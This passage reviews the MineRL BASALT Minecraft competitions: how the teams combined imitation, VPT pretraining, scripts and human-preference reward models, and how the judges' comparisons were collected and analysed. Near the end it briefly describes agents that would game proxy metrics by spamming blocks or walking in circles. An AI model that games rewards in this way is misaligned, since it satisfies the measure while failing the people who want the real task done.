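Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts the future slightly. If the next state depends partly on chance, the formula averages over the possible next states. In the example with values 2 and 0, V is about 2.13. If an action with Q = 3 leads to that state and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 3 − 2.11 = 0.89.

A single network therefore supplies both the policy and the reward. Training searches for the Q-function whose implied rewards are higher for the demonstrators' behaviour than for the agent's own. Adversarial methods have much the same aim but train a policy against a separate reward or discriminator network, which is often unstable. Behavioural cloning is stable but doesn't account for where actions lead, which IQ-Learn does through V(s′). obsidian used the online version, in which the agent also plays the game and trains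 on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations.

Garg and colleagues had tested IQ-Learn on Atari games and simulated robots, including Hopper, where it matched the expert from a single demonstration. Matching the expert is better evidence of learning than a middling score, which an agent can earn partly by staying upright. BASALT was still a tougher test, because staying alive does not complete a task such as building an animal pen.

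obsidian gave its agent a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Swimming, for example, requires an agent to repeat the same action for many steps, and the recurrent agent learned to do it. It also learned to stay near its waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off, which Shah and colleagues describe as a large part of the difference between success and failure on that task.

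Between tasks, the team changed only the available actions, how the network received the inventory, the training time, and a few settings such as model size and training sequence length. Nobody on the team had to write down what a waterfall or a pen was, but some of its other choices did draw on knowledge of the game or the demonstrations. For instance, the team removed the moments when a demonstrator did nothing, and it let the agent end an episode only when the agent was confident enough, because the agent tended to stop too early.

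NotYourRL, which placed third, also submitted an agent trained only by imitation, after its learned reward model had failed to help. None of the top teams in 2021 used the ten hours of live human feedback available.

### What VPT added in 2022

Demonstrations for the 2021 contest were scarce, but the internet has an enormous number of Minecraft videos. These videos show what a player saw but not which keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning cannot use them directly. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to infer the missing key presses.

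They hired contractors to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They then used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken at each frame of a video. The model uses later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes the job far easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the reason. On recordings held out from training, the model identified 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly.

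Baker and colleagues then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos and discarded the parts with overlays or the wrong style of play. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining 70,000 hours or so with actions. They used behavioural cloning to train a network of half a billion parameters to predict those actions from past frames only. Training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

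VPT could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by placing blocks under its own feet. An untrained agent would almost never get even one log, because cutting it takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions. An agent that attacks with a probability of one half at each step would manage this once in 2⁶⁰ attempts on average. VPT was still much less productive than a person, making 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play compared with the contractors' 5.44.

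After behavioural cloning on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house, the model made 213 times as many crafting tables and began making stone tools. These results don't measure the quality of the houses. When Baker and colleagues instead trained the model further with a reward function for each step toward a diamond pickaxe, it made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its attempts. BASALT teams had no such function to train on.

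VPT also had no way to receive a goal, so the BASALT teams had to direct it to each task themselves. Baker and colleagues wrote that "we cannot ask the model to perform specific tasks", although in their early experiments, text from video captions steered it weakly.

### The 2022 leaderboard

For 2022, Milani and colleagues list eleven teams along with the two human players and the random agent:

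| Entry | Average | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human player 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| JustATry | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.02 | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| TheRealMiners | −0.16 | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.28 | −0.38 |
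| yamato.kataoka | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| corianas | −0.25 | −0.05 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.24 |
| Li_and_Ivan | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.72 | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Miner007 | −0.37 | −0.07 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.52 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

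Most teams are below zero, probably because the two people's high ratings went into the average against which the organisers measured everyone.

Two claims in the organisers' account of the 2022 competition don't match its tables. The text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but the team's four scores average 0.73 (and add up to 2.91). The organisers use 0.73 in *BEDD*. They also write that 10 teams beat the baseline in 2021 and 11 in 2022, but the leaderboards show 7 and 8. The leaderboards list 10 and 11 teams in total, so the organisers may have counted every team.

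GoUp finished 0.60 ahead of second place in 2022, a wider lead than any team had in 2021. It scored 1.05 above the baseline and 1.44 below the weaker of the two human players. The baseline, VPT with some further behavioural cloning, scored 1.03 above the random agent. According to the organisers, every 2022 entry could find its way around the world, but the entries differed in how well they placed blocks and how coherent their actions were.

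### GoUp: VPT for walking, scripts for building

GoUp's designers noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. They trained VPT further on the cave-finding demonstrations and used it for the walking. Trained image models found the targets, hand-written code did most of the rest, and a state machine switched between these parts.

The team trained its image models on 25,750 labelled images, far fewer than KAIROS had used the year before. Of these, 10,000 were for detecting caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountaintops. Two of the models drew boxes around the objects they detected, so the agent could locate an animal or a cave in its view.

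The scripts also checked the results of their actions. When the classifier found flat ground, a script made a few test moves and compared the images before and after to confirm that the ground was flat. If it wasn't, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, it tried somewhere else. To build the house, the agent followed scripts for pillars, walls and doors. The program used the screen image to judge which stage the building had reached, and it detected straight lines in the image to correct the direction the agent was facing.

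This is probably why GoUp scored 1.11 on the house while KAIROS had scored −0.06 the year before, although both teams had coded the building by hand. KAIROS replayed one person's recorded actions, without adjusting them if the ground was uneven or the agent was facing slightly the wrong way. Scores from the two years cannot be compared directly, but nobody made progress on the house in 2021, and only GoUp did in 2022, when the next-best team scored 0.04.

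GoUp did worse at finding caves than at building, and UniTeam beat it on the cave task. Judges' more detailed answers suggest that GoUp could reach places likely to have caves but often failed to find one there. Milani and colleagues write in *BEDD* that its cave detector may be at fault, for which GoUp had labelled as many images as for any other target.

### UniTeam and voggite: two ways to use the demonstrations

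UniTeam's agent copied people directly. Instead of training a network to imitate the demonstrations, it searched them for the moment most like the present and did what the person had done next. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, set out the procedure:

1. Before the agent starts, run VPT over a set of demonstrations. VPT converts each moment into a long list of numbers that reflects what is on the screen and what has happened recently.
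2. During the task, convert the agent's current situation into numbers in the same way.
3. Find the recorded moment whose numbers are closest, by adding up the differences between the two lists. For example, the lists (3, 1) and (1, 2) are 2 + 1 = 3 apart.
4. Copy the demonstrator's actions from that moment onward, one per step, and measure the distance again at each step.
5. Search again when the two situations have drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds) in any case.

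The agent needs no training beyond VPT's own, and a new task only needs new recordings. Ordinary cloning can blend what different people did in similar places, but this agent avoids that by following one person at a time.

The team later tested the method on FindCave in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2024), using 100 of the 5,466 cave recordings. Preparing these took 32 minutes, while training VPT further on the same recordings took 108 to 212 minutes. Over three runs in 20 worlds, the search agent found a cave 43 percent of the time, compared with 28, 33 and 24 percent for three sizes of VPT with further training.

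These percentages measure only part of the task. Malato and colleagues removed the agents' ability to end the episode and counted a success when an image classifier they had trained detected a cave for five seconds without a break. An agent that walked into a cave without recognising it would pass, whereas in the competition it also had to end the episode there. The test is also noisy. The largest VPT model was the best of the three VPT models in the team's 2023 version, at 30 percent, and the worst in 2024. The search agent came first both times.

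In the competition, UniTeam's average of 0.13 came almost entirely from its 0.56 on caves. It averaged about zero on the other three tasks, better than the baseline but far below GoUp. Searching for similar moments seems well suited to walking and looking around, but building depends on details that two similar-looking moments may not share, such as which side of a pen is still open.

voggite kept to ordinary behavioural cloning and repaired one of its known faults. A typical demonstration of the waterfall task lasts 84 seconds, or about 1,700 steps, and the player may pour the water in just one of them. A model that never pours is then right about that action 99.9 percent of the time. The team gave rare actions more weight in training, so that missing them cost more.

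voggite's members had also noticed that some actions mark a change of purpose. After a player pours the water, for example, the next job is to climb down and find a view. The team wrote several of these triggers into the agent by hand, along with the change that should follow, such as making it less likely to walk forward once it has started building. To try out ideas quickly, they ran VPT over all the demonstrations once, stored the output and trained only a small network on top of it. The team's 0.43 on waterfalls was second only to GoUp, but its pens and houses were about as good as the baseline's or slightly better.

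### Writing the behaviour instead of the goal

The organisers chose tasks whose reward functions would be hard to write, but such tasks can still be scripted. A script only has to produce one acceptable result in most situations, while a reward function has to cover every situation that might come up. A programmer who can't define a beautiful waterfall can still script an agent to climb, pour water, step back and turn around.

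KAIROS in 2021 and GoUp in 2022 both used learning for perception and walking, while people specified the goal. Team members read the task description, decided what it required, chose which features of the world mattered and put the stages in order. The agents acted on human intent, but their designers had inferred it. This approach works well for making a waterfall, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can work out from feedback what someone wants.

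*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' paper on BASALT's sister competition, notes that winning solutions in Minecraft contests often contain hard-coded rules specific to the environment.

The results also allow a more favourable view of learning. In 2021, obsidian scored almost the same as KAIROS, used nearly the same code for all four tasks, and did clearly better on the cave and pen tasks. For a fifth task, KAIROS would have needed new stages and perhaps thousands of new labels, while obsidian would have needed demonstrations and a few changed settings. The competition scored only four fixed tasks, so this adaptability did not count towards obsidian's score.

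The 2022 results look worse for learning, since GoUp finished far ahead of the methods that relied mostly on demonstrations. VPT helped scripted agents as well as those methods, because it handled walking through unfamiliar terrain, which is hard to write by hand, and let GoUp's designers concentrate on finding targets and building. But no team entered obsidian's 2021 method, IQ-Learn, unchanged in 2022. KAIROS came closest with a version that added human preferences and finished just below the baseline, so the leaderboard does not show how plain IQ-Learn would have done with VPT.

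GoUp's lead also depended on which parts of a task its designers had scripted. It made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but judges rated it much lower on the fuzzy parts of the task, which were its choice of location and the quality of its picture.

### Prizes for the intent

BASALT's organisers knew that teams might place high on the leaderboard without following the competition's intent, which Milani and colleagues say is usually possible in competitions of this kind. In response, the organisers let teams choose their own methods and offered separate prize money for interesting research.

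In 2021 the organising committee gave a single prize for creativity to NotYourRL. In 2022 five advisers each chose a team to receive $1,000. They read a description of each approach, watched its videos and could look up its score. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, one chose KAIROS and none chose GoUp. The advisers tended to prefer elegant and ambitious ideas even when the results were poor, and both KABasalt and KAIROS had finished below the baseline with methods for learning from human preferences.

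Teams still earned the most by placing high on the leaderboard. First place paid $7,000, second $4,000 and third $3,000. GoUp came first and earned more than any other team, but UniTeam came close, with $4,000 for second place and $2,000 from the advisers. KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with a state machine, earned $1,000 for attempting what the organisers had hoped to see.

Milani and colleagues suggest that future organisers could adjust the balance between the two kinds of prize. They also recommend giving teams several different working baselines at the start. The 2022 teams received only a behavioural cloning agent, so any team that wanted to train an agent on comparisons or corrections had to build the tools itself before it could test its idea.

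## Teams that tried to learn a reward from human preferences

BASALT's organisers wanted to see agents learn from people's judgements of their behaviour. The best-known way to do this is to train a reward model on comparisons. The organisers describe three teams that worked on this: NotYourRL in 2021, and KAIROS and KABasalt in 2022.

### From comparisons to a reward

The method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment and trains to maximise predicted reward. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on these choices, which changes the rewards it predicts for the agent.

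The model gives a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's total, R, is the sum. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B then follows the formula for choosing between two videos, with β set to 1:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one comparison is −log of the probability the model gave to the clip the person picked. For a draw, it is the average of the values for picking each clip.

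Suppose the model gives the three frames of clip A rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and those of clip B 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The totals are 1.2 and 2.0, so the model gives A a 31 percent chance of being preferred. If the person picks A, the cross-entropy is −log(0.31), or 1.17. Training raises A's total and lowers B's, each in proportion to 0.69, the probability the model gave to B. A step of half that size moves the totals to about 1.55 and 1.66, which raises A's chance to 47 percent and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.75. In practice the step changes the network's weights, so similar frames in other clips also gain or lose reward, and a few hundred answers can provide a reward for millions of frames that nobody has judged.

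People also sometimes press the wrong button. If the model is 99.9 percent sure of B and the person picks A, the cross-entropy is 6.9, and that one mistake distorts the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which limits the cross-entropy for a mistake to about 3.

With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues trained agents that nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robots. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips without a hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

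Comparisons between clips of the same length don't determine the reward's baseline, which matters for BASALT. If the reward model adds 1 to every frame, both clips' totals rise equally and no prediction changes, but the agent's best policy can change. Positive rewards on every frame encourage the agent never to end the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end at once. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero and removed early endings from their environments, so their agents never had to decide when to stop. BASALT agents did, because ending the episode was part of each task.

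### NotYourRL: labels made by rule

NotYourRL followed *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which added demonstrations to learning from human preferences. The agent first learns to imitate the demonstrations, so the judges have something better than random behaviour to compare. It then trains on the reward model while people continue to make comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games, though in most of these experiments a program with access to the game score made the comparisons instead of a person.

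NotYourRL ran out of time to collect human judgements, so the team generated every label with three rules, which Shah and colleagues list in their account of the 2021 competition:

- A clip of a human demonstrator beats a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent beats a clip of a player that acts at random.
- A clip from later in an episode beats one from earlier, on the assumption that an agent earns most of its reward near the end.

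Ibarz and colleagues had also used the first rule, but only to supplement other comparisons. It helped in three games where an agent rarely finds points on its own, and hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrators had played poorly.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four BASALT tasks. But training the agent on it did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted the agent trained only by imitation.

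### How a reward model can be accurate and useless

The same three rules produce the labels for every task, whether it is a waterfall or an animal pen, and only the recordings change. A network can predict most of these labels by telling human play from machine play, perhaps by detecting when an agent's camera jerks about or stays pointed at a wall.

If each rule supplies a third of the pairs, a model that recognises the three kinds of player perfectly but guesses when comparing late clips with early ones gets 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or 83 percent, of the pairs right. It can reach that score without any information about waterfalls, pens or even progress through an episode.

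An agent trained on such a reward learns to look more like a person playing Minecraft, which the demonstrations had already taught it. The labels never compare two of the agent's own clips on merit. If the agent pours water over a cliff in one clip and spins on the spot in another, both rank below the human's clips, and the only rule that could rank them against each other is based on time. Reinforcement learning needs a comparison on merit because the agent has to choose among the things it might do. Shah and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the good and bad examples were distinct enough but gave too little information about the underlying task.

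Ibarz and colleagues had pointed out that learning from automatic labels of this kind is close to adversarial imitation. No person expressed a preference, so NotYourRL's result is better evidence about imitation than about learning from human preferences.

Some members of KAIROS later tested the first rule on its own. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) used a Minecraft task with a known reward, chopping trees, and hid the reward from the agent. The agent could collect up to four logs per episode, always in the same world, and the team had 25 demonstrations. They compared their method with SQIL, a simpler method that has no reward model and gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes 0.

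DIP-RL's best episodes reached all four logs, as people always did, but SQIL collected 13.8 percent more logs per episode averaged over 800,000 steps of training. Both outperformed an agent that received the true reward but had no demonstrations, DIP-RL by 149 percent and SQIL by 184 percent. The demonstrations clearly helped, but turning them into comparisons and learning a reward from those did no better on average than simply marking the demonstrations as good. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that DIP-RL may have done worse because its reward kept changing as the agent trained. The experiment covered one easy task in one world, so it is weak evidence about tasks where a learned reward might capture finer distinctions.

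### Two attempts with VPT in 2022

KAIROS, which had won in 2021 with scripts, entered a learning method called Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL) in 2022. PIQL combined VPT and human comparisons with IQ-Learn, the imitation method that the team obsidian had used to place second the year before. According to Milani and colleagues, the agent produced videos of itself attempting the task as it trained, and people compared them in pairs. A small extra output layer on the VPT network learned from these comparisons to predict reward.

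The agent's Q-function then had two sources of information. IQ-Learn reads a reward out of the Q-function, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and pushes it up on the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, in its standard form, minimises the squared error

[Q(s, a) − γV(s′) − r̂(s, a)]²

where r̂ is the reward model's prediction. Written this way, both terms act on the same quantity. The first makes the implied reward high wherever a demonstrator went, and the second makes it match what the judges' answers suggest. If the reward model is still poor, the second term pulls the Q-function away from what the demonstrations support.

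Two more terms limited changes to the policy. One was a behavioural cloning loss on the demonstrations. The other penalised the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy, which measures how much an update changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. This penalty discourages sudden changes that could destroy what VPT had already learned.

KABasalt planned a more conventional approach, starting with imitation and preference learning from the demonstrations and then training a reward model on people's comparisons. Its main contribution was software. VPT was incompatible with the standard open-source libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, so the team built compatible versions of the policy and the reward model. Milani and colleagues mention "myriad challenges" and report that the team was still developing the method after the competition.

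Both teams won research prizes, but KAIROS averaged −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, just below the baseline's −0.32. These gaps are small compared with the 1.03 between the baseline and a random agent. KAIROS beat the baseline on caves and houses, and KABasalt on houses alone. Both did worst relative to the baseline on the animal pen. The baseline was VPT with behavioural cloning, which both teams also used in some form, so they would probably have scored about the same even if their agents had learned nothing from the comparisons.

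### Why the attempts may have fallen short

NotYourRL had no human feedback, which explains its result well. Shah and colleagues thought real judgements would most likely have helped. This explanation is harder to assess for the 2022 teams, because Milani and colleagues don't report how many comparisons either team collected.

The competition allowed ten hours of live feedback, or two and a half hours per task if split evenly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that rate, a team could make 1,800 to 3,000 comparisons for each task, more than the backflip took. But those clips lasted one or two seconds, which is long enough to see a robot flip over. A judge deciding whether a pen is closed and holds two sheep may need to watch for half a minute. At a minute per pair of clips, a team could make only 150 comparisons per task.

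BASALT also limited teams to four days of computing for all four tasks. Ibarz and colleagues trained for 50 million steps on each Atari game, which is more than 900 hours of play at normal speed. Even if Minecraft ran ten times faster than normal and never paused for training, four days would cover only about as much play as one of those games. VPT reduces the amount of play needed because it can already walk and chop, but KABasalt had to spend much of its effort getting the software to work.

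There is also evidence that reinforcement learning on VPT was unstable. The 2022 baseline chose among 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements, or more than a million possible actions at each step. Novoseller and colleagues found this too many to learn with their data, so for chopping trees they cut it to 24 button combinations and 9 camera movements. Building a house needs most of the controls, so the actions can't be cut in the same way. Such training was still possible in principle, since Baker and colleagues had used it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, but they had a hand-written reward for each step and far more computing power than a BASALT team.

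A later experiment counts against the remaining possibility, that the method itself is weak for game agents. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, pre-trained an agent on 9,875 hours of people playing Bleeding Edge, a team combat game on Xbox. Players start on an island and leave by one of three launch pads. The researchers wanted the agent to use one particular pad every time.

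The pre-trained agent reached one of the three pads in 56 percent of its attempts. After further training on 300 good recordings, 100 per pad, it did so in 89 percent, spread fairly evenly over the three. The researchers then used rules to generate comparisons between attempts. An attempt that reached the chosen pad beat one that reached another, reaching any pad beat reaching none, and a faster attempt beat a slower one. They built the reward model on the agent's network, and it predicted more than 90 percent of unseen comparisons correctly after about 100 examples. A reward model built on a random network did worse at every number of comparisons. The agent then trained on a single reward for each complete attempt and learned to reach the chosen pad consistently.

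Like NotYourRL, Jelley and colleagues used no human judges, and their reward model was similarly accurate. Unlike NotYourRL's rule, theirs ranked the agent's own attempts by the goal itself, so a model that predicted the labels had to distinguish the right pad from the wrong ones. This shows that a reward model can steer a pre-trained game agent when the labels reflect the goal. The task is much easier than BASALT's, though, because it takes about ten seconds, the agent could already do it some of the time, and a few lines of code can check whether it succeeded.

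The three BASALT attempts cannot show whether people's comparisons would have improved on demonstrations alone. A fair test would train the same agent twice with the same computing time, once with real comparisons and once without, and have judges compare the results. NotYourRL ran roughly this test, but with generated labels instead of people's comparisons. KAIROS and KABasalt each entered one agent, so the effect of the comparisons on its score cannot be separated from the effects of a different algorithm and a lot of unfinished engineering.

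### Preference training since BASALT

Training on preferences has since spread to agents built on language models, often without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the formula for P(A preferred) stays the same, but R becomes, up to a scaling factor, the logarithm of the trained model's probability of producing a response divided by the original model's. If training has made response A twice as likely and response B half as likely, and the scaling factor is 1, P is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent. Training raises P when A is the preferred response. The agent doesn't need to play the game while it learns, which removes the least stable part of the older method.

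*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) adapts DPO to tasks with many turns by counting only the agent's own words, not the environment's replies. It pairs winning episodes with losing ones. In *Learning to Reason and Navigate* (2025), the preferred instruction for a navigating agent is the one that leads it to the next step on the shortest path. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) describes families of methods that build pairs from success rates or task scores, as well as one that compares the agent's actions with an expert's at each step, much as NotYourRL did with clips. These methods work around a shortage of human judges, but a success rate requires someone to define success in code, and BASALT's tasks were chosen because that is hard.

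*Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to turn images and text into plans for a reinforcement learning agent. The preferred and rejected plans in a pair may differ only in one goal, the order of two steps or a priority, and the method gives more weight to pairs that are hard for the model. NotYourRL's pairs differed much more, since each compared a human with a beginner. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization* reports that some existing algorithms for learning from a fixed set of comparisons still suffer from unstable training and widely varying results.

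*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) also uses BASALT's own tasks. It tests Mirror, an agent that chooses its actions with a video-prediction model, alongside the BASALT baselines on the 2022 competition's worlds. Fixed criteria replace the judges. An agent succeeds at FindCave by entering a cave or a ravine, and at MakeWaterfall by pouring the water and having the waterfall in view when the episode ends. The MakeWaterfall criteria drop the original requirements that the waterfall be beautiful and the picture scenic.

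## What the recorded human judgements show

BASALT's organisers had people judge beauty and style, and in 2023 they published the judgements in a dataset called BEDD. It contains 3,049 comparisons between videos from the 2022 competition, each with the judge's written explanation and answers to narrower questions about what the players did. These records help to show whether comparison by people works as a measure. They also provide evidence about why the agents fell short. The agents may not have learned what people wanted, or they may have been unable to do it.

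### Collecting the judgements

In 2021 the organisers used a small pool of contractors as judges. In 2022 they recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid jobs. Candidates needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent. They also had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player.

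For each comparison, the software picked one of the four tasks at random, then chose two agents whose comparison would most reduce the uncertainty in the TrueSkill ratings. The judge picked a winner or called a draw, answered the narrower questions, and explained the choice in at least 100 characters.

The 65 judges spent 273 hours on the 3,049 answers. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, expecting each to take 15 minutes, but judges needed only about five, so they earned around $44 an hour. The total cost was $14,849, or $4.87 per usable comparison.

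Collecting 273 hours of human judgements is feasible once a year, but not as a routine check during development. It takes 27 times the ten hours of live feedback that a team's training code could use. Milani and colleagues released the videos and software partly to reduce this work. A researcher can record a new agent in the same worlds and then needs judges only to compare it with the stored videos. Milani and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the judges' choices, which would give quick feedback between human evaluations, but they still want people to make the final comparison.

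### Draws and discarded answers

The organisers discarded 417 answers, about 12 percent of those they received. They identified these mainly from the written explanations, since careless judges copied text from one answer to the next or wrote something irrelevant. Milani and colleagues recommend that future competitions also require explanations.

In 2021 judges called a draw in about 80 percent of comparisons. The rate in 2022 was much lower:

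| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Draw rate | Comparisons with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| Animal pen | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
| House | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |

A ranking needs more comparisons when many of them end in draws. At the 2021 draw rate, 1,000 comparisons produce 200 winners, while at the overall 2022 draw rate of 37 percent they produce about 630. The organisers collected extra answers for the pen and house tasks because so many of those comparisons were draws.

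The lower draw rate might mean that the 2022 agents differed more from one another, but other changes could also explain it. Milani and colleagues point out that the judges came from a different pool. The 2022 judges also had to justify their choices, and the narrower questions gave them more reasons to prefer one video. The 2022 videos also included two skilled human players and an agent that acted at random, which are easy to tell apart from the rest. The draw rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the agents improved.

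The top and bottom of the leaderboard give better evidence that the judgements work. On all four tasks, both human players finished above every agent, and the random agent finished last. The judgements are less informative about the middle, where eight teams had average scores between −0.15 and −0.38. The software also chose pairs of videos to make the ranking more precise, not to measure how often two judges agree about the same videos.

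### Why the explanations made a poor score

Milani and colleagues also tested whether the tone of the explanations reflected how good the agents were. They used an automatic tool to label each explanation positive, neutral or negative, and looked at six players.

| Player | Average score | Positive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Human player 2 | 2.43 | 92% |
| Human player 1 | 2.17 | 92% |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 74% |
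| UniTeam | 0.13 | 66% |
| Baseline | −0.32 | 65% |
| Random agent | −1.35 | 63% |

Judges clearly preferred the baseline to the random agent, yet their explanations were almost equally positive about both. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant differences were between the human players and the agents.

The likely reason is that each explanation covers two players, but the tool gives it one label that counts for both. One judge of the pen task wrote that the left player had met all the requirements, while the right player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". Because the winner and the loser share a label, the random agent benefits from praise for its opponents. Milani and colleagues suggest that politeness may also have played a part, because the judges knew that the videos came from players in a competition.

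The tone varied more by task. About 80 percent of explanations were positive for caves and 76 percent for waterfalls, compared with 57 percent for pens and 63 percent for houses. The explanations were useful for catching careless judges, but scoring them this way mostly failed to show which agent was better.

### Failing to grasp the goal, or failing to act

The overall choice combines parts of each task that the narrower questions cover separately. Some of these questions are about whether something happened, and others are about which player did it better.

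| Task | Did it happen? | Who did it better? |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Entered a cave | Searching, reaching likely areas, noticing a cave in view, realising it had found one |
| MakeWaterfall | Made a waterfall; ended the video looking at it | Choice of location, quality of the picture |
| Animal pen | Closed pen, two animals of one kind, no other kinds, a gate, next to a house, harm to the village | Choice of location, searching for animals, getting them into the pen |
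| House | Harm to the village | Location, resemblance to a house, choice of blocks, match with the village's style, looks |

Judges also said which player seemed more human on every task, and which moved more efficiently on the cave and waterfall tasks.

Milani and colleagues report detailed results for the same six players. No agent beat the human players on any question. On the waterfall task, GoUp came close to the humans only in how often it made a waterfall, not in its choice of location or the picture it took. Its builders had trained a detector for mountaintops, which are only a rough substitute for places where a waterfall would look good. The agent could make a waterfall, but nothing in its design represented the "beautiful" and "scenic" parts of the description.

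The agent had trouble with caves for a different reason. Its designers had given it the right goal, and it could reach areas likely to contain caves, but its detector probably failed to recognise the caves there.

These results rest on 394 comparisons, so each of the six players appears only about 33 times per task. The form also told judges to call the choice of location a draw if neither player made a waterfall, so an agent that cannot pour water cannot show whether it has learned what makes a good place for a waterfall. The questions about taste are informative only for agents that already have the basic skill, and most of the 2022 entries had little skill at building.

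*BEDD* gives a similar warning about harm to the village. It predicts that a random agent will score poorly on everything except avoiding harm. An agent that achieves nothing may also damage nothing, so a good score on that question does not show that the agent understood the instruction.

*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the 2022 baseline's failures on the waterfall, pen and house tasks to the agent using only a short stretch of its recent observations, which kept it from carrying out long plans. In the waterfall task, for example, a player has to remember where they poured the water while walking away to find a view. An agent that has learned what a good final picture looks like could still fail because it has lost track of what it has done.

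### The demonstrations and their proxies

The demonstrations gave agents much of their information about the goal. BEDD has 13,928 videos, made mostly by 20 contractors who earned $20 an hour. The videos contain 26 million frames, each paired with the player's keys and mouse movements. At 20 frames a second, this comes to 361 hours, but the organisers' account of the 2022 competition gives a figure of more than 600 hours.

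In 2021 Shah summarised imitation learning experiments in which the best training settings depended on whether the demonstrations came from people or from an agent trained on the true reward. One difference between the two kinds of demonstration is that people pause to think. An agent trained by behavioural cloning can learn to copy these pauses, so the code released with BEDD removes the frames in which the player did nothing.

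The organisers calculate that 95 percent of the demonstrations succeeded, counting any episode the player ended by hand as a success. This would include one cave recording in which the player pressed Escape within two seconds, probably by accident. It would exclude 67 others in which the player found a cave but kept exploring without ending the episode. It would also exclude a contractor who finished a waterfall and looked at it for three minutes until time ran out. Such mislabelling is rare, but a viewer would easily judge these recordings correctly.

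Milani and colleagues also offer three rough measures, or proxies, for researchers who need to know whether training is going well. The time a person needs indicates how hard a task is:

| Task | Average length of a demonstration |
|---|---|
| FindCave | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 seconds |
| Animal pen | 119 seconds |
| House | 391 seconds |

The number of right-clicks roughly matches the number of blocks a player places, with about 180 for a house and 20 to 40 for a waterfall or a pen. The number of steps with a movement key pressed approximates the distance travelled. An agent that never moves has probably not found a cave, and an agent that never right-clicks has not built a pen.

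The organisers warn researchers not to train agents to maximise these numbers, which stop being informative once an agent is rewarded for raising them. An agent rewarded for right-clicks could cover a field with blocks, and one rewarded for movement could walk in circles.

### Alignment or competence in Minecraft

People interested in AI alignment have disagreed about whether a good BASALT agent would say anything about alignment.

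Critics argue that an agent trained on human judgements about pretty waterfalls has practised making them, as it would any other task. Success would show that the training worked on the cases it covered. It is harder to tell whether values learned in one setting would still guide a system in another where nobody has given it feedback.

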